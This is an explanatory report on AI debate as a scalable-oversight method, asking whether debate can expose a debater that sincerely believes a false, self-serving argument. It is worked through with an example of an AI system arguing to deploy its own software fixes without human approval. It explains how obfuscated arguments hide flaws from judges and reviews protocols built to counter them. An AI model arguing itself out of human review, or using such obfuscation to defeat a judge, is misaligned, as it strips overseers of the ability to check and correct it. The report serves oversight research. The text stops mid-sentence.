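# Whether AI debate can expose a debater who sincerely believes a self-serving argument

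## What AI debate is, and how a sincere debater differs from a liar

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than humans or outperform them at a task. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, and training rewards whichever system the judge picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

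The proposal addresses a gap in ordinary training. People can demonstrate a task to an AI system if they can do it themselves, or rate the system's attempts if they can only recognise a good result. Neither method helps when an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. A second AI system could point out flaws, but some of them may not be real, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and so on. The proposal compares this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program has chosen a good move, but can let two copies of the program play the game out and count the score.

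### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

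The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debate exists to produce the training signal, so after training the system can answer questions without debating.

Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of dispute through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the judge trusts the rest of the tree because a debater with a better objection would have used it. A debater that changes its mind partway through loses the game. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she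 would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

### The refutation claim

The five rules reward debaters only for winning, and they assume that the judge cannot check the answers alone. Debate therefore rewards truth only if the debater with the false answer tends to lose. Irving and colleagues make this condition their central claim, arguing that a debater will find it "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

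Three further hopes depend on it. The first is that at the game's Nash equilibria, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that training by self-play, in which a model competes against itself, will find such an equilibrium and stay near it. The third is that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems built without the safety method. A proof from complexity theory lends support under idealised conditions, including unlimited computing power for the debaters.

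Real debaters will only ever get close to the equilibrium. The 2018 paper expresses the hope that debaters near equilibrium will sometimes miss arguments but will not intentionally mislead the judge, and it concedes that this is "far from a solid argument". A debater that has convinced itself of a false conclusion fits this description, because it has missed an argument and is not misleading anyone on purpose. Sincere error can therefore occur even when debaters behave as the paper hopes.

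### Falsehood, lies and the "honest" debater

The refutation claim is about lies. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they tell someone else something they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. A politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, has not lied even if there are no weapons. A true statement can also be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied because he believed his statement was false and wanted the interrogators to believe it.

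Work on debate mostly sets aside the distinction between a sincere debater and a liar. In their one experiment, Irving and his co-authors had two players argue over which digit an image showed. They labeled the players in advance, calling the one assigned the wrong digit the liar and the other honest. Both players were search procedures that picked pixels to reveal, and they had nothing anyone would call a belief.

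*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes debates between humans with a similar division of roles. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The labels fitted because the researchers chose puzzles that their debaters understood. They also told the judges that exactly one player was trying to be helpful and make true claims. If the player defending the worse answer sincerely believed it, this would misinform the judges, because both players would be trying to do so.

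In this report, as in the field, an "honest debater" is one that defends the correct answer, whatever it believes. A "sincere debater" is one that believes the claim it defends. Unless otherwise noted, that claim is false.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a debater convinced of a wrong position could defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the right one, which would undermine debate's central premise. Sincere belief alone doesn't support that conclusion. A liar has to keep its story separate from what it actually thinks, and because the story is false, it conflicts with the facts somewhere. A debater who believes the false story avoids the first difficulty but still has the second.

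An example from the 2018 paper shows the other handicap. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, have seen a photograph of a cat that the judge has not seen. Alice truthfully points to the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, says the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the spot, and that she can reveal a pixel to prove the green does not. Bob loses because the pixels contradict him, and he would have lost in the same way if he had sincerely mistaken the eye for grass. It is much less clear how far this applies to questions that no single piece of evidence can settle.

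### Three debaters with one false conclusion

An invented example makes the difference concrete, and the later sections return to it. An AI system maintains the software of a payments company. It writes fixes, and an engineer approves each one before it goes live. In a debate over whether to keep that rule, the system argues that it should deploy its own fixes without human approval. The argument is self-serving in the sense used here: its conclusion would give the arguer more freedom, power or security. It has four premises:

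1. The past error rate is low. Engineers have rejected 12 of the last 3,000 fixes, and none of the 3,000 would have caused a catastrophe.
2. Delay is expensive. Waiting for approval costs the company about 200 dollars per fix.
3. Future errors will resemble past ones.
4. No rare catastrophic error lies in wait among the future fixes.

The company can check the error rate against its records. It can also look up how long fixes wait for approval, though how much an hour's delay matters is a judgement about what the company values. The claim that future errors will resemble past ones is a forecast, and it is less reliable if the system will take on new kinds of work once nobody reviews it. The claim that there will be no catastrophic error is also a forecast, and 3,000 clean fixes support it less than one might think.

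Suppose an ordinary error costs 5,000 dollars, a catastrophe costs 1 million, and engineers would catch either. Skipping approval saves 200 dollars per fix and adds 20 dollars in ordinary errors (0.4% of 5,000), a net saving of 180. The change therefore saves money on average only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1.8 in 10,000 per fix. With no catastrophe in 3,000 fixes, the usual 95% upper bound on that chance is about 3 divided by 3,000, or 10 in 10,000, so the records are consistent with the system being either right or badly wrong. Even this bound assumes that future fixes come from the same mix as past ones, which is the third premise. And even if the change saves money on average, the company must still decide whether to accept any chance of ruin in exchange for a steady saving.

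Now suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 5 in 10,000 per fix, with all of the risk coming from changes to the backup routine. Each unreviewed fix then saves 180 dollars but carries an expected loss of 500 dollars, so the conclusion is false. There would still be about a 22% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 3,000 fixes, since $(1 - 0.0005)^{3000} \approx 0.22$, so the records could be misleading even if nobody had doctored them.

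Three different debaters could defend this conclusion. The liar knows about the backup routine and asserts the fourth premise anyway.

The obfuscator knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from having seen many such arrangements end badly, but cannot identify which premise fails. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates like this, in which both sides know the conclusion is wrong and neither knows where the flaw is. An obfuscator would probably break the four premises into a long chain of plausible sub-claims. It is lying about the conclusion, though perhaps not about any single step.

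The sincere debater has looked at the same clean record and drawn the natural inference, and it believes all four premises and the conclusion. It doesn't know that the conclusion is false or where the argument fails.

Debate's designers did not promise to catch a sincere debater. Barnes and Christiano describe their goal as a mechanism for learning anything that a model knows, and they concentrate on harm from misalignment rather than incompetence, meaning cases where the model foresees a consequence that its supervisors would dislike and doesn't tell them. A sincere debater isn't hiding anything. But if a bad argument persuades the company's engineers to give up the approval step, they have lost it whatever the system believed. Debate may still help, because the opponent may know something that the sincere debater doesn't, and debate is meant to bring out such knowledge.

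### What it means for a model to believe something

All of this assumes that a language model can believe things. As a working definition, a model believes a claim if it keeps the same stance when asked about it repeatedly and in different words. Carro and colleagues asked a model each question five times, took the most common answer as its stance, and then reworded the question to see whether the stance changed. They did this outside any debate, because a model's choice of side in a debate may reflect what it expects the judge to like. They call their method "relatively weak" and note that researchers have not agreed on a better one.

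The test catches a debater that adopts a position only during the debate, since its answer should change once the debate is over. It is less useful against a debater that keeps pretending afterwards. A model that has learned to call unreviewed deployment safe, in every context and wording, will pass as a believer regardless of what else its network has encoded about backup routines. Self-serving claims make this problem worse, because the model still has a reason to pretend after the debate ends.

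### Four ways to expose a false claim, and which of them need a lie

The most direct way to expose a bad argument is for the opponent to name the step that fails and the judge to check it. This works whether or not the arguer believes the argument, but the opponent has to know about the backup routine and the judge has to be able to confirm the danger. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model on both sides so that the debaters are equally strong. This helps against a liar, because the opponent has the knowledge the liar is concealing, but it may hinder the opponent against a sincere debater, because a copy of a system that overlooked the flaw has quite possibly overlooked it too.

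A debater can also be exposed by showing that it contradicts itself, and Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to the rules for this purpose. The opponent may question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made a statement and does not know what was said afterwards. A debater that invents its story must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed story to attack, or risk contradicting its copies. In the deployment case, the opponent could ask a copy which fixes might destroy data. A liar has to remember to leave out the backup routine every time, while a sincere debater answers that it knows of no such fix, and its copies agree. Cross-examination works best against invention, but it can also help somewhat against sincere error, because people and models can sincerely hold contradictory beliefs.

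The judge may also notice signs of insincerity, such as hesitation, evasion or an answer that sounds prepared. This requires a lie, or at least some gap between what the debater thinks and what it says. So does a more technical proposal in the 2018 paper, to let each debater read the other's activations, the numerical states inside its network. According to the paper, this should make intentional lies trivial to discover, if not to refute. A sincere debater has no intentional lie to discover, and a judge who has learned to look for signs of lying may even count their absence in its favour.

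Finally, training gives a debater less reward when its argument loses, which makes the model less likely to use that argument again, whether or not the model believed it. But this affects only arguments that the judge has already rejected, so one of the other three routes must have worked first. Training also reinforces a false argument each time it wins. And because the reward depends on what the model says in debates, a model that loses with a sincerely held argument for unreviewed deployment could stop making the argument while still believing it.

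## What the proofs guarantee, and how obfuscated arguments defeat them

The main theoretical support for the refutation claim is a proof from complexity theory, the field that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The proof needs a precisely defined judge, so Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm, H, that reads the question and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 or 0. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

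### Why perfect debaters can settle any PSPACE problem

Alone, H can answer only the questions in the class P, those that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If an AI system may give H a piece of evidence to check, H can also handle the class NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Debate adds a second system that attacks the first. Suppose Alice defends a claim $q$ with a statement $x$, Bob replies with a statement $y$, and H then decides. Alice has a winning statement if

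$$\exists x \, \forall y : \; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, there is some $x$ for which H accepts the claim whatever Bob replies. A third statement adds another "there is" to the formula, a fourth adds another "for every", and so on. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

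For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, produces the right answer. The proof of this theorem takes two lines, because a textbook result turns every PSPACE problem into an alternating formula of this kind. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the basic idea was already present in work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers that make "there is" and "for every" choices.

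PSPACE contains some very hard problems, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues don't expect trained systems to solve all of them, and they describe the theorem as an analogy. It gives them hope that the models' ability, rather than the judge's weakness, will limit what debate can supervise.

The proof does not depend on what the debaters believe. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next statement given the earlier ones, and H sees only the statements. If Alice's claim is false, Bob has a winning reply to everything she could say, including anything she says because she believes it. Under the theorem's assumptions, a sincere false claim therefore loses just as a lie does. This result requires perfect play from Bob but not from Alice.

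### A sincere miscount

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes there are up to some large number. In a smaller version with an invented mistake, Alice sincerely thinks that 91 is prime, so she reports 26 primes up to 100 instead of 25. She must then split the range in two and give a count for each half. She says 15 for the numbers up to 50 and 11 for the rest. The two counts have to add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it, and they repeat the process.

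| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

When only 91 is left, the judge checks that 7 × 13 = 91, and Alice loses. The judge has added a few pairs of small numbers and tested one number for primality. Even for a range up to a hundred-digit number, about 330 halvings are enough, although nobody could list all the numbers in it.

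A lying Alice would have done no better. Knowing that 91 is composite, she could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming that there are 16 primes up to 50. Bob would then have followed a different path, and she would have ended up calling another composite number prime.

To win this debate, Bob has to know at every split which half contains the miscount. That is easy for primes up to 100, but for numbers of $n$ bits the best known method of counting primes exactly takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, and the theorem assumes Bob has the computing power. The dispute also has to end in a step that the judge can check, as it does with 7 × 13.

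The third requirement is evidence that neither side can fake, such as arithmetic or the pixels in the image games. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The deployment argument from the previous section meets these requirements only in part. Its first premise is that engineers rejected 12 of the last 3,000 fixes. If the system had miscounted, an opponent could keep halving the log until one disputed fix remained, as Bob did with the primes. But the premises that future errors will resemble past ones and that none will be catastrophic are about fixes nobody has written yet, so halving never reaches one that the judge can inspect.

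The theorem does cover some claims about the future, because debaters can settle a dispute about a simulation in the same way, by comparing the state at the midpoint and following the half they disagree about. This works only if the simulation is deterministic. If chance is involved, a misaligned Alice could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable. A sincere optimist could do much the same unintentionally, by imagining the outcome that suits her view at each step. Irving and colleagues leave open what a natural debate protocol for such simulations would look like.

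### Ignorance, free choice of sides and imperfect play

The judge also needs a safe result when a question is too hard for the debaters. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. A sincere debater won't admit ignorance, since it thinks it knows the answer, but its opponent can claim that nobody knows.

This is a strong move in the deployment case because the opponent doesn't have to know that the backup routine is dangerous. It can repeat the earlier calculation, which showed that 3,000 clean fixes are too few to establish that skipping approval saves money. A judge can follow that reasoning, and it refutes the claim that the records show the change is safe.

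But a debater can raise doubts of this sort about almost any forecast. Irving and his co-authors warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything. Researchers would notice that failure. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't convince the judge of that. A confident, sincere debater is likely to cause this second kind.

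AI debaters choose their own answers, so they aren't forced to lie, whereas human competitive debaters often have to defend a side they think is wrong. This choice gives a debater that knows the truth one less reason to lie, but it has no effect on a debater that is sincerely mistaken. If the opponent shares the mistake, the two may agree.

Irving and colleagues briefly consider unintentional misstatements, in a variant where a separate agent makes each statement and earns its own reward. A later agent on Alice's side would then have no stake in defending an earlier agent's false statement, but it might defend the statement anyway if it shared the earlier agent's belief. The judge must also grade every statement in the middle of a debate, which is often harder than deciding who won.

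When play falls slightly short of optimal, a correct answer can lose even if everyone is sincere. Suppose Alice thinks that 91 is prime and 97 isn't. Her mistakes cancel, so she correctly reports 25 primes up to 100. Bob can still beat her by following the splits down to 91 and exposing that error. Irving and his co-authors note that behaviour near the optimum depends heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much weight the judge gives to a better argument compared with the exposure of a flaw. A judge who punishes every exposed flaw would reject Alice's correct total.

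### Cross-examination and other ways to pin a debater down

Ordinary language leaves more room for vagueness than arithmetic does, as Barnes and colleagues found when they had people debate physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. The argument uses "the iceberg" in two ways. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the overflow depends on the displacement of the ice and air together, which doesn't increase. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could switch to the meaning that made it true.

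Cross-examination removes this escape, because the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that has no information about which step is under attack. The opponent asks the copy several times, perhaps ten, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the answers agree, the opponent attacks the step they make false. If they vary, the opponent can show the judge two that conflict. The opponent is a copy of the same model, so it should also be able to predict the answers and plan its attack around them.

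Barnes and colleagues argue that, in the complexity-theory version of debate, cross-examination extends the method from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. The gain comes from computations too detailed to fit in the debate transcript. A debater can describe the state of such a computation only loosely, but cross-examining copies of the debater commits it to a definite answer about every part.

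Cross-examination can also catch people who switch between two meanings without noticing. In a sample debate, the dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to a claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". The claim is true only if the range includes 5 as well as 7, but the argument has already counted 5 among the smaller primes. A debater who had sincerely counted 5 twice would have to say, when asked, whether the range includes 5, and the opponent would then know which step to attack.

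Sincere Alice, by contrast, always believes that 91 is prime, so ten copies of her would all say so. Their answers help Bob only by committing her to a claim that he can attack if he knows the factors of 91.

The image experiment in the 2018 paper gives a rough idea of how much a liar gains by changing its story. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could adapt. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The judge was a small image classifier, so the exact numbers won't carry over to arguments in words. But a sincere debater has only one story, so rules that stop debaters from changing their stories don't take any advantage away from it.

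Two other rules deal with sincere error more directly. When each debater says the other has made a mistake, the judge can't tell which accusation to pursue. Barnes and Christiano therefore let a debater choose the next point of dispute by giving up a small part of its score. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained that a debater who has found a real mistake will recover those points, while one who is bluffing will keep giving up points and lose. A sincerely mistaken debater would probably give up even more points than a bluffer, because it expects to find the flaw.

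The other rule concerns probabilities. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the other says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets its best average score by stating the true probability. With logarithmic scores, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 more than the honest one when the statement is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 less. The penalty is the same whether the debater is exaggerating or believes the number it gives. But the rule works only when the judge can find out whether the statement was true.

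### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All these methods work best when the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes found how easily an honest debater can lack this knowledge when she argued both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes and colleagues write that the honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

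The same difficulty arises in prime counting if the debaters can count exactly only in ranges of up to 1,000 numbers and have to estimate anything larger. Suppose both happen to know the correct total for a range of 1,024,000 numbers, and Alice claims four primes too many. Each time she splits a range, she estimates the count for each half, then adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to the total she claimed for that range. Bob can only guess which half is worse, and each guess leaves about half of the remaining errors in the half he didn't choose. After ten splits the debaters reach a range that they can count, and the chance that it still contains an error is only about 4 in 1,024.

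Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In their version, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, a small number of steps are wrong, and the argument is too long to search. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number made by multiplying two very large primes that are extremely hard to find. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number is composite and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

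1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably identify it could also find the factors. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the test.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice. The proof behind the test is fairly short, so the honest debater could persuade the judge that a mistake in it would be easy to find, while a factor of RSA-2048 would be hard to find. A sincere debater is also unlikely to make this argument, since anyone who understood the proof would stop believing the conclusion.

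Their construction in formal logic is more worrying because it works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. It is the first claim if A is false and the second if A is true, because F is false. The debater then splits each claim again. To defend A, it picks another uncertain statement B and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. When A is true, both of these are true, so the split adds no errors. When A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Splitting the second claim in the same way gives four claims, each equally likely to be the only false one.

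After $d$ rounds of splitting, there are $2^d$ claims, and still only one is false. After 10 rounds, a single random check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. If training ran many such debates with one check in each, the debater defending the false conclusion would win about 99.9% of them, and training would reinforce arguing this way.

Having the debaters state probabilities barely helps. Suppose the dishonest debater claims a 95% chance that the whole argument is sound, which implies that each final claim has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being false. The honest debater, who knows that one of the claims is false, puts the chance at 1 in 1,024. A logarithmic scoring rule favours the honest debater, but by an average of only about 0.002 per debate, and only if the judge can check the final claim perfectly.

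### What the human debates measured

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for making such arguments in plain language. The debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues for the claim, then repeats the procedure on whatever it has to defend next.

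As far as the researchers could tell, the recipe worked for every physics question they studied, including questions about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They found no easier way to locate the flaw in the resulting arguments than to go through every step.

These results came from trying out debates and adjusting the rules, and nobody measured a success rate. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics* and wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early on they planned to compare judges who had read a debate with judges who had read nothing or only one side's explanation, but they dropped the plan, partly because paid online judges rushed through the task. The early debates were still unreliable with better judges, who spent about an hour on a debate and could question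 the debaters. Later the team admitted only judges who passed a short test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, to find careful readers who weren't experts.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* credits Barnes with demonstrating that the debate protocols of the time would fail when debaters are equally powerful but have limited computing power. That is fair for the mathematical constructions, but Barnes was more cautious about natural language. She told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the problem. They had written several of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could become good at producing them with practice. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically.

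The debates provide even less evidence about sincere error. The researchers chose puzzles that their debaters understood, and avoided questions where a debater could report that something happens but not explain why. One such question was about slinkies. Videos clearly showed what a slinky did, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily explain it. Those choices made it easier to see whether honesty was winning, but they excluded the situations where an intelligent debater is most likely to be sincerely wrong.

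### Why the judge can't simply distrust long arguments

Correct arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right once someone has broken them down for a non-expert, so a judge can't safely reject every argument of that kind. Barnes and Christiano give two partly finished honest arguments as examples. In one, less than half of the argument already took about 30 steps. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%, so a judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

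An argument may have 60 independent steps, all of which have to be right. If the judge is 99% sure of each step, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion, even when an honest debater has done everything correctly.

The judge might instead look for arguments that don't match how the debater reached its view. Honest debaters fail this test too, because an expert often reaches an answer through intuition and shortcuts, then has to build a longer argument for someone who lacks them. A sincere but mistaken debater might even pass more easily than an honest expert, if it gives the judge the argument that convinced it.

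The honest debater's knowledge can be equally hard to explain. It might be sure that a conclusion is wrong because a rule of thumb worked throughout its training. Barnes told Filan that debate could in theory check such a claim by splitting the training data in half and asking how well the rule had worked on each half. But a model doesn't remember all its training data, so it couldn't do this well. In the deployment case, an opponent may have learned from many examples that systems without review tend to cause disasters, but be unable to point to those examples.

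These limits greatly weaken the theory's guarantees. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin supplies a written proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices and with a small chance of error. In practice, the argument has to be short enough for the debater to write out in full. Both debaters could then submit complete arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. This check doesn't depend on what the debaters believe or require an opponent who already knows where the flaw is.

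The basic deployment argument has only four premises, so it is easily short enough. A checker would still have trouble with the fourth, because they can't find out by reading whether a future fix will cause a catastrophe. A sincere debater can therefore win with a short, clear argument if the judge accepts a forecast that the evidence doesn't support.

Barnes and Christiano leave open two possibilities for longer arguments. The debaters might be able to find flaws reliably in some restricted class of arguments, or an argument might be robust enough that a few wrong steps don't overturn it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) builds on an idea close to the second.

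### Can a sincere debater produce one by accident?

Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscation as deliberate, done by a debater who knows the conclusion is false. But their recipe for an obfuscated argument doesn't require that knowledge, because it begins with an answer that "may or may not be true". Most of the other steps are things sincere people do when they argue, such as choosing supporting claims that are likely to be true if their answer is right, and presenting them in a reasonable way. Barnes and Christiano also mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years, so at least some sincere arguers have evidently made mistakes that their colleagues couldn't find for a long time.

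But the recipe hides the flaw by choosing claims that are about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, which spreads suspicion evenly over the whole argument. A sincere debater has no reason to do this. Its error stays wherever its misunderstanding is, and an opponent may be able to guess roughly where that is. Suppose the deployment argument has 1,024 final claims and eight of them are about backups. An opponent who knows that backups are where such systems usually fail has to check at most eight claims.

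Training could make the difference smaller. If a debater wins more often with long arguments, training will tend to make it produce more of them, even if it never aims to confuse anyone. Its belief in the conclusion could stay the same while training selected the arguments that opponents were least able to refute. This is an inference from how the rewards work. The human debates couldn't test it because the people defending wrong answers knew the answers were wrong.

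It is therefore plausible that a sincere debater could produce an obfuscated argument by accident, but nobody has measured how often this happens. How much it matters depends on what the opponent knows:

| Debater | What the opponent knows | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | The conclusion is false, and which step fails | Name the step |
| Obfuscator | The conclusion is false | Some step must be wrong |
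| Sincere, against an opponent with the missing fact | The conclusion is false, and which step fails | Name the step |
| Sincere, against an opponent who has seen similar arguments fail | The conclusion is probably false | Some step is probably wrong |
| Sincere, against an opponent with no contrary information | How much the evidence can support | Nobody knows enough to accept the conclusion |
| Sincere, against an opponent who shares the error | Nothing that counts against the conclusion | None |

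Unlike an obfuscator's opponent, a sincere debater's opponent may not even know that something is wrong, so the sincere debater's argument doesn't have to be long or confusing to succeed.

An opponent with no contrary information can still win the deployment debate by showing that 3,000 clean fixes are too few. That objection is simple to make when the safety claim is a single premise. But if the debater divides the claim into hundreds of claims about particular kinds of fix, each with its own clean record, the opponent has to argue that many small doubts add up to a large one. An honest debater with a long but correct argument would face the same objection, and the judge could not easily tell the two cases apart.

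## Debate protocols designed to stop obfuscated arguments

A debate protocol can deal with flaws that nobody can find by rejecting any argument that the debater hasn't written out in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took this approach in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate. One debater, Alice, writes an argument in which a person could judge every step. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

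The name refers to the reduced work for both the debaters and the judge. If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest debater needs only about $T \log T$ computational steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge makes a fixed number of judgements however large $T$ is. Alice can't hide a flaw behind a subclaim that is too hard to check, because Bob can go through the steps one at a time and predict what a person would say about each. He can catch a sincere mistake the same way, provided he predicts the judge's verdict rather than relying on his own opinion of the step.

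Doubly-efficient debate requires much longer arguments than recursive debate, the version that obfuscated arguments defeat. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. Under doubly-efficient debate, the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection a reviewer might raise. In recursive debate, the debaters follow one line of dispute through smaller and smaller subclaims. Suppose a model reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and a person could judge each step only after breaking it into another 1,000. The full argument would have a million steps, while debaters who expand only the disputed step would write about 2,000.

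### Making Alice show where Bob is wrong

Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers published in 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. In the version of July 2026, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
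2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These figures imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
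5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters go back to step 2.
6. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the claim is true. Alice gains or loses the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

In these exchanges Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise at each level, so the human verdict counts most. In earlier recursive protocols, Bob lost to obfuscated arguments because he had to point to the false subclaim and couldn't. Here he only has to give each subclaim a probability that matches his uncertainty. If he knows that one of 60 subclaims is false but not which, he gives each a 1 in 60 chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't reliably pick a subclaim where his estimate is far off.

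Suppose a sincere, overconfident Alice argues for ending human approval of software fixes, using the four premises from the earlier example. She gives each premise a probability of 0.95, and Bob gives each 0.70. If we assume for simplicity that the premises are independent, Alice puts the conclusion at $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ and Bob puts it at $0.70^4 \approx 0.24$.

The protocol never asks for Alice's own probabilities, so her 0.95 doesn't affect the score. If Bob's first estimate for the conclusion was also 0.24, she can't catch him being inconsistent. She has to pick a premise and say that he is too low on it. Say she picks the fourth, that no rare catastrophic error lies in wait. She gains 0.30 if the judge finds it true and loses 0.70 if not. Her average over many debates depends on how often premises like this one turn out to be true:

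| Share of such premises the judge finds true | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|
| 95%, as she expects | +0.25 |
| 70%, as Bob estimates | 0 |
| 50% | −0.20 |

Her conviction gains her nothing unless such premises are true more often than Bob estimates. She would do better with the first premise, that the past error rate is low, because the company's records confirm it. Bob would lose 0.30 on that premise, so with training he should learn to accept it and doubt other premises instead. If he assigns the four premises probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, he still gives the conclusion a probability of about 0.26.

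This helps an opponent who has no contrary information. Bob only has to give a number that Alice can't beat. He doesn't need to know about the backup routine or persuade anyone that 3,000 clean fixes prove little.

If Bob shares Alice's conviction, he will also say 0.95. The scoring could still correct them both, because it rewards Alice for showing that Bob's estimate is too high, even when the estimate is for her own premises. If such premises are true only half the time, she would gain 0.45 on average by saying his estimate is too high. But she has to try this first, and a model that is sure of its premises may rarely do so.

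### What the theorem promises

The main theorem has two parts. Completeness says that Alice can win with the truth. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, a condition explained below, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average whatever Bob does. Here $d$ is the number of levels in the debate and $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. Soundness says that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward down to

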